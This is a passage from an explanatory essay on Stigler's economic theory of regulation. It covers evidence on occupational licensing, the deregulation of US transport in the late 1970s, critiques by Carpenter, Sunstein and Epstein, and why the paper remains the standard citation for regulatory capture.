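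The broadest test so far covers more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, scored occupations by how much harm a mistake could do, how complex the work is, and how closely practitioners deal with the public. They based the scores on descriptions of job tasks, including government descriptions from 1939 and 1977, to compare earlier laws with the work as it was then. Occupations that scored higher on any of the three measures were more likely to be regulated in 2020, by 7 to 9 percentage points for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations). States also tended to regulate higher-scoring occupations earlier. Barbers and cosmetologists are exceptions, since every state licenses them although their scores for harm and complexity are below average.

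Carollo and colleagues explain why this finding need not support public interest theory, though it appears to. If customers value the assurance that a licence provides, licensing increases demand for the service as well as restricting its supply, and practitioners gain from both. In their model, even politicians who care nothing for the public's welfare license risky occupations more readily, because practitioners in those occupations have more to gain and so lobby harder.

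Carollo and colleagues' other findings are harder to explain without self-interest. They predicted how many new immigrants would enter each occupation in each state before 1940, using where earlier immigrants from the same countries had settled and what work those immigrants did in other states. States were more likely to regulate an occupation that faced more of this competition, even when the number of practitioners was the same. Many early licensing laws also required American citizenship, which is no test of skill, so they were probably not just a response to customers' difficulty in judging foreign training.

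They also collected the founding dates of state professional associations in nine occupations. Within five years of an association's founding, the state was about 20 percentage points more likely to regulate the occupation than a state without one. The trends did not differ before the founding. The civil engineers, whose national society at first opposed licensing, showed no effect. These results support Stigler's emphasis on organisation more directly than his own urban variable did. However, practitioners may have founded some associations because they already wanted a law, in which case the founding marks the start of a campaign and is not the cause of the regulation. Maryland's nurses wrote in 1906 that state registration had been the main early work of all the nurses' associations.

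The newer study by Carollo and colleagues nearly reverses Stigler's pooled result on size and cities. From 1870 to 1940, the number of practitioners strongly predicts early regulation, and a more urban population goes with slightly later regulation. Stigler used an occupation's share of the labour force and its concentration in large cities, while Carollo and colleagues used the number of practitioners and the urban share of the state's population. Even allowing for these differences, Stigler's finding about cities looks fragile. The newer finding about numbers does not clearly support the role he gave to votes, because it has another possible explanation. In *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation*, Mulligan and Shleifer argue that a regulatory institution has a fixed cost, so a state with more people to regulate has more reason to set one up. Carollo and colleagues favour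 this explanation for the early licensing laws.

Licensing has also spread to less risky and less complex work. Carollo and colleagues estimate that it covered about 6 percent of American workers in 1950 and more than 20 percent by 2020. States replaced more than half of their milder rules, such as voluntary certification, with licensing, and permanently lost or repealed fewer than 5 percent of the policies in the data. They conclude that public and private interests both drove licensing, and that political incentives can make it stricter than the public interest justifies.

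### What licensing does to wages and quality

In *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, a study of 44 countries, Hartley and Kleiner (2026) estimate that licensed workers earn 6 to 19 percent more than similar unlicensed workers. Capture theory predicts such a premium, but wages would also rise if licensing improved service and customers were willing to pay for it, so the premium alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

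Separating them requires asking whether customers get enough in return for higher prices. Kleiner and Soltas attempted this in 2023 and found that consumers valued licensing more, and that its net effect on welfare was better, in occupations that many states license than in those that few do. Carollo and colleagues build on this work and add that their three scores for risk, complexity and contact explain about 30 percent of the variation in what consumers would pay for licensing. There may therefore be a good case for licensing surgeons even if there isn't one for licensing barbers, and an average over all occupations would hide the difference.

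### Can effects reveal intentions?

When Stigler reprinted the paper in a 1975 book, he argued that a policy's stated goals are sometimes unrelated to its results, and that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Carpenter, writing in ProMarket for the paper's fiftieth anniversary, calls this principle logically incorrect. A rule can give large, established firms a lasting advantage even if nobody designed it to.

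Carpenter's example is a regulator that approves new products and learns from experience, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Suppose two companies submit equally promising drugs, and one has thirty earlier products while the other has none. (The numbers are invented.) The regulator knows less about the newcomer, so a careful regulator that wants only to protect patients may ask it for more evidence or take longer to decide. Over many decisions the older firms do better, and an economist who looks only at the results could mistake this for capture. Carpenter reports that he and his colleagues found this model fits the agency's behaviour far better than Stigler's does.

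In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Carpenter extends the complaint to the whole field and calls its standards of evidence "rather low". Studies show that a regulator's decisions match what an industry wants, but seldom rule out that the public wanted the same thing. This objection applies to Stigler's regressions, which relate laws to the groups that stood to gain but contain no direct evidence of what legislators intended. But Carpenter's own model does little to explain the Texas and Louisiana rule, which treated trucks differently according to how many railroad stations they served. That number has nothing to do with how well a regulator knew the firms that owned the trucks.

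## How did the thesis fare after 1971, and why is the paper still cited for capture?

Within a decade of Stigler's paper, the United States dismantled much of the regulation he had used as evidence. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and interstate trucking in 1980, and freed the railroads to compete at about the same time. It eventually abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board and the ICC. This was awkward for a theory in which industries acquire regulation to keep out competitors. If truckers and airlines had enough political power to win protection, they might have been expected to keep it, but politicians took it away while much of the industry objected.

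### Gerald Ford changes his mind

In 1970–71 Peltzman worked for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and sat on a committee studying reform of railroad and trucking regulation. He recalls in ProMarket that the time seemed right because the country's largest railroad, the Penn Central, had just filed for bankruptcy and others were close to bankruptcy. Truckers and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, lobbied hard against any change. The railroads and the firms that shipped freight stood to gain from more competition, but they did not lobby for it.

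Then Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, called everyone on the project to a meeting at the White House. Most of the 435 representatives, he said, had a few truckers and a Teamsters local in their districts, and the lobbying had frightened many of them. He wanted the plan dropped, and it was. In 1975 Ford, by then president, told the economist Paul MacAvoy to make transport deregulation the council's highest priority and said he wanted a bill within 18 months, according to Peltzman, who heard this from MacAvoy. Within five years every item on the 1971 agenda was law.

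Ford's 1971 lecture fits Stigler's paper, but his reversal does not. Peltzman thinks the old system had become a political liability. Inflation was accelerating and Nixon's wage and price controls had failed, so a politician could gain by pointing to a major sector where prices were falling. The railroads' rents had disappeared. Congress had nationalised the Penn Central and was covering its losses, which reached several billion dollars, from the federal budget. The cost of regulation, which shippers had borne through freight rates, now fell visibly on taxpayers. This suggests that the visibility of a cost matters, an idea Stigler had set aside when he discussed oil quotas.

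The silence of the railroads and shippers in 1971 is harder to explain. They were well informed and had a lot at stake, so Stigler's theory implies that they should have lobbied. Peltzman argues that firms spend years learning to deal with a particular set of institutions, and reform makes that knowledge worthless. That is plausible, but it adds to the theory, and by itself it would imply that nothing ever changes.

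### Did deregulation come where the gains had gone?

Peltzman's *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989) examined the question industry by industry. Deregulation should come when the market failure disappears if the public interest theory is right, but under the economic theory of regulation it should come when the groups that benefit lose political influence or their gains become too small.

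The Chicago economist Gary Becker had explained in 1983 why shrinking gains matter. His argument depends on deadweight loss, the part of one group's loss that no other group gains. In Rasmusen and Zupan's invented market, if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, raising the price from $2 to $3 costs consumers $3.75 and brings the producer $3.50. Raising it from $5 to $6 costs consumers another $2.25 but brings the producer only 50 cents. Consumers' loss for each dollar the producer gains therefore rises from about $1.07 to $4.50. As a regulation becomes more wasteful, its victims have more reason to oppose it and its beneficiaries have less reason to defend it.

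The airlines show how this can happen. Because the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares, airlines competed by adding flights, and the share of seats they filled fell from 63 percent in the 1950s to 48 percent in the early 1970s. Passengers still paid high fares, but the airlines spent the money flying empty seats. Peltzman estimated that regulation had been worth about 10 percent of revenue to the companies and their employees until the late 1960s. By 1978 the companies were getting nothing from it. Baily (1989), in *Summary of the Papers*, reports his verdicts on this and six other cases:

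| Industry | What had changed | Does the economic theory fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Competition from trucks and the cost of subsidised services used up the gains | Yes |
| Airlines | Extra flights used up the gains | Yes |
| Stockbroking | Big investors found ways around the fixed fees | Yes |
| Banking | Savers moved their money to institutions without interest-rate caps | Yes |
| Oil | OPEC's price rises upset the balance between producers and consumers | Yes, if one counts the earlier quotas |
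| Trucking | Little: union drivers earned a premium of over 30 percent, and it was growing | No |
| Long-distance telephone | Microwave transmission made competition possible | Public interest theory fits better |

The paper's two discussants, Roger Noll and Michael Levine, disputed the evidence. They said that railroads had been losing money for years before deregulation and that the gains from regulation had been rising in airlines and telecommunications.

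Peltzman was also inconsistent about whose gains he counted. He acknowledged that airline unions might still have been benefiting in 1978, but treated the companies' losses as decisive. In trucking, where the companies were also doing badly, he treated the drivers' gains as decisive. He may have been right both times, since the truckers' wage premium was large. But the theory did not specify which group to look at, and if he had applied a single rule to both industries, at least one verdict might have changed. His treatment of the two industries illustrates Posner's 1974 complaint that the theory could accommodate almost any observation.

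Trucking does not support public interest theory either, since there was little sign of market failure when regulation began and no new technology when it ended. Deregulation was also only partial, because the 1980 law left traffic within each state to that state. Teske, Best and Mintrom (1994), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation and Trucking Deregulation*, used data from all fifty states and concluded that truckers still held most state regulators captive a decade later. That supports Stigler, whose own trucking data came from the states, but it makes federal deregulation more puzzling. The same industry kept its protection in most states and lost it in Congress, so market conditions alone can hardly explain the difference.

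### Did economists help to bring it about?

Susan Dudley, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2007 to 2009, gives Stigler some of the credit for the regulatory reforms of the late 1970s. In Lancieri and colleagues' anniversary volume, she writes that think tanks championed his insights and policymakers followed. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the airlines and then on trucking, with help from the law professor Stephen Breyer, and President Carter backed reform. Noll, in *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform*, also writes that the reforms rested largely on economic research.

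Economic research is broader than Stigler's theory, however. Flights within a single state, which the Civil Aeronautics Board did not regulate, cost much less per mile than flights between states. A senator could use that fact without any theory of why the board existed. The idea of capture did come up in Congress. Donald Baker, a Justice Department official whom *Preventing Regulatory Capture* quotes, told a Senate hearing in February 1975 that agencies with broad discretion had generally used it in favour of the people they were supposed to regulate. But his complaint is closer to Lowi's objection to vague powers than to Stigler's market in votes and money.

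If Dudley is right, the paper's success is a problem for its thesis, because Stigler's model leaves out politicians acting on economists' arguments. Stigler did not entirely rule out such influence. He warned in his conclusion that the victims of state favouritism would be helpless until somebody worked out the logic of political life, so he seems to have thought that understanding it could help them.

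### Rules that industries fought

While controls on prices and entry were disappearing, Congress greatly expanded social regulation, meaning rules on health, safety, the environment or civil rights. Stigler had conceded that some regulation burdens the industry it covers, citing heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he called such cases exceptional. By the end of the 1970s, they were no longer exceptional. Peltzman writes in a 2022 article, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, that the expansion was by some measures unprecedented and that the affected industries invariably resisted it.

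The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who held Dudley's old job from 2009 to 2012, calls Stigler's claim that industries "as a rule" acquire their own regulation false, "even a kind of fairy tale". One of his examples is a 2014 rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars. Carmakers strenuously opposed it, and he puts its expected cost at more than $600 million a year. The rule grew out of a child-safety law, and he thinks it absurd to suggest that the industry procured that law. In his experience, companies that threaten or reward politicians are usually trying to stop regulation. He would have accepted the claim if Stigler had written "in some important cases" instead of "as a rule".

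Sunstein helped to make the rules he lists, and he does not count how many others fit Stigler's account better. Still, Stigler claimed that his account holds "as a rule", so the burden of proof is his, and he offered statistical tests of only two kinds of regulation. Carpenter objects that Stigler was thinking of whole systems of control over an industry, not single rules about cameras, but reaches the same conclusion as Sunstein with a better example. Established drug manufacturers fought the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 "tooth and nail", although both laws made it more expensive to enter the industry, which should have pleased them.

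Richard Epstein, another legal scholar, accepts that interest groups drive regulation but thinks industry loses to other groups far more often than Stigler supposed. Unions won exemption from antitrust law in 1914 and a series of labour laws in the 1930s. Women's and civil rights groups took only two years to overturn a 1976 Supreme Court decision that let employers exclude pregnancy from their benefits. Tenants keep winning rent control because they all vote locally, while many landlords do not.

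This last example is the most damaging to Stigler because tenants, who are numerous and each have a modest stake, fit his description of the losing side. Epstein argues that popular pressure overwhelms industry on notorious issues, while industry does well on details that few people notice. A scandal may therefore produce a major new law, which companies gradually weaken once the public stops paying attention.

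### From acquiring regulation to living with it

Peltzman restates the thesis in a similar way. He separates the creation of regulation from its operation, and concedes that industry often, perhaps mainly, resists the creation. Industry opposed the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. Once a law is in place, however, the industry usually plays a prominent part in how officials administer it.

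Dudley cites fuel economy standards. In 2009 carmakers joined President Obama in endorsing tighter standards, perhaps because a national standard spared them from differing state rules and put foreign competitors at a disadvantage. *Conversable Economist* points to the banking reforms of 2010, whose costs large banks could bear more easily than small ones. Many small banks have since disappeared. Neither example shows that the industry designed the rules to gain an advantage, and Carpenter's warning about inferring intentions from effects applies to both.

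The restatement is easier to believe than the original, but it gives up a great deal. It abandons the claim that industry as a rule acquires its regulation, and replaces "primarily for its benefit" with a prominent role. It also brings back the older story of Huntington and Bernstein, in which an agency begins as the industry's opponent and ends as its friend. The railroad lawyer Richard Olney had foreseen this in 1892, when he advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the ICC. The older the commission got, he predicted, the more it would take the railroads' view, so the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". (*Preventing Regulatory Capture* notes that writers often cite this letter as proof of capture, though it is only a prediction.)

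Peltzman admits that economists still have no good theory to explain the creation and abolition of agencies. He also mentions "reverse capture", where regulation creates the industry, as with biofuels. Stigler's theory does not cover this case because it begins with an existing industry that wants something.

### Capture that weakens rules

Stigler looked for capture in regulation that keeps competitors out. Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that most of the worry in recent decades has instead been about what they call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets officials to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks and savings institutions they supervised.

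Stigler's mechanism can explain lax enforcement as easily as it explains entry control. A bank gains a lot when rules are loosely enforced, while a borrower has little reason to keep track of a bank regulator's rulings. But if an industry can bring about deregulation for its own benefit, then deregulation, the usual Chicago remedy, is not always a cure for capture.

Carpenter and Moss set a high standard for anyone who alleges capture of either kind. The accuser must define the public interest in a way that evidence could contradict, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. The accuser must also show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it. They think the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting this standard, but even there they find intent and action hard to prove.

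Karthik Ramanna, who teaches business and public policy at Oxford, doubts that anyone can meet the first requirement. A regulator who is lenient towards tobacco companies may be captured, or may sincerely believe that adults should be free to smoke. People who disagree about that freedom will also disagree about whether the agency serves the public.

Lancieri and Zingales suggest a cruder check, which they call a "screaming test". A rule that helps consumers should hurt the industry a little, so one that draws no hostile comments, lobbying or campaign donations is probably useless or worse. The rear-view camera rule passes easily. But companies would object just as loudly to a rule that cost them $600 million and helped nobody, so passing the test doesn't show that a rule helps consumers.

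### How the paper became the reference for capture

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out. Posner, who named the economic theory of regulation in 1974, called capture "a poor term but one that will do for now". He thought Stigler's approach had the advantage of replacing a military metaphor with the neutral language of supply and demand. Stigler's approach also allowed for groups other than the regulated firms to win. On the narrow definition that Posner adopted forty years later, Stigler's central thesis is not about capture, because an industry that gets the law it wants from the legislature has no agency to take over.

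The paper still became known for capture. In *Who Will Regulate the Regulators*, an anniversary episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, Zingales says the paper "really generated the idea" behind regulatory capture. Altshuler is more accurate in saying that Stigler supplied an economic explanation for what political scientists had already described. Most writers now use "capture" to mean industry influence over either legislatures or agencies, and Stigler's theory plainly fits that broad definition.

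That does not explain why they cite Stigler more than the people who made the argument before him. Coglianese offers three reasons in The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler's Economic Theory of Regulation*. The first is drama, since Stigler turned the regulator, usually the hero who protects the public, into the villain. The second is that the story contained a good deal of truth. The third is timing. In 1964, 77 percent of Americans said they could trust the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time, and within a decade the figure had fallen to 36 percent. The left believed corporations owned the government, and the right believed the government was spoiling markets.

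Timing, particularly within economics, helps explain the paper's influence better than drama and truth alone, because Kolko's history had a similar twist and at least some of the same truth. Peltzman argues in Chicago Booth Review that by 1970 economists wanted a reason for the perverse effects they had found, and Stigler gave them one in the form they liked best, a model of rational choice. Kolko's argument was about particular businessmen in particular decades, whereas anyone with data on who stood to gain could apply Stigler's to barbers, airlines or banks.

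The famous sentence also helped keep the paper cited, because a more careful claim would have drawn fewer attacks. Peltzman now calls the thesis "overstated but highly provocative", and doubts that anyone would have commemorated its fiftieth anniversary without the provocation. Carpenter, who thinks Stigler was largely wrong, credits him with giving critics a clear target.

Stigler's Nobel prize is probably the least important reason the paper is still cited. Diana and Michael Thomas write in *George Stigler's theory of economic regulation at 50* that the committee cited the article in its 1982 award. By then Posner and Peltzman had built on it and deregulation was well under way. The prize may have helped the paper's reputation outside economics. Ramanna notes that the economist Murray Weidenbaum, defending deregulation in 1987, invoked both capture theory and the value of Stigler's Nobel.

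### Who cites it now

Peltzman found 13,521 citations of Stigler's article on Google Scholar in early 2021, 1,270 of them from 2019 or later. EconPapers, a database of economics research with much narrower coverage, listed 1,259 in July 2025. Coglianese counted three times as many citations of the article in leading American law journals as of the major works of Bernstein, Huntington, Kolko and Lowi combined.

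These numbers measure how often scholars cite the paper, whether or not they agree with it. Economists have largely given up on general theories of regulation and now study particular cases, and Peltzman observes that the paper has become the standard citation for acknowledging the industry's interest. Some scholars still apply it more directly. The special issue of *Public Choice* that the Thomases introduced in 2022 includes a study of power utilities in Quebec and Ontario before 1944 and another on regulation and inequality.

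Writers on policy also cite Stigler. Dudley uses him to argue against proposals from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley to break up large technology companies and police their conduct. She compares these proposals to the ICC's regulation of railroads. She suspects that Facebook supports new rules on privacy and content because smaller rivals would find them harder to follow. Her suspicion is reasonable, but so far it rests only on Facebook's motive. Carpenter and Moss would ask for evidence of what the company did and what effect that had.

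Stigler's approach has had its largest practical effect outside the United States. In 2002 Simeon Djankov, Shleifer and two colleagues compared how countries around the world regulated starting a business. They concluded that strict rules brought no visible social benefit and seemed mainly to help politicians and bureaucrats. The World Bank then built a programme that tracked such rules country by country and pressed governments to relax them. Carpenter and Moss object that the study allowed for only two kinds of regulation, good and captured, so that evidence of some capture became a case against strict entry rules everywhere.
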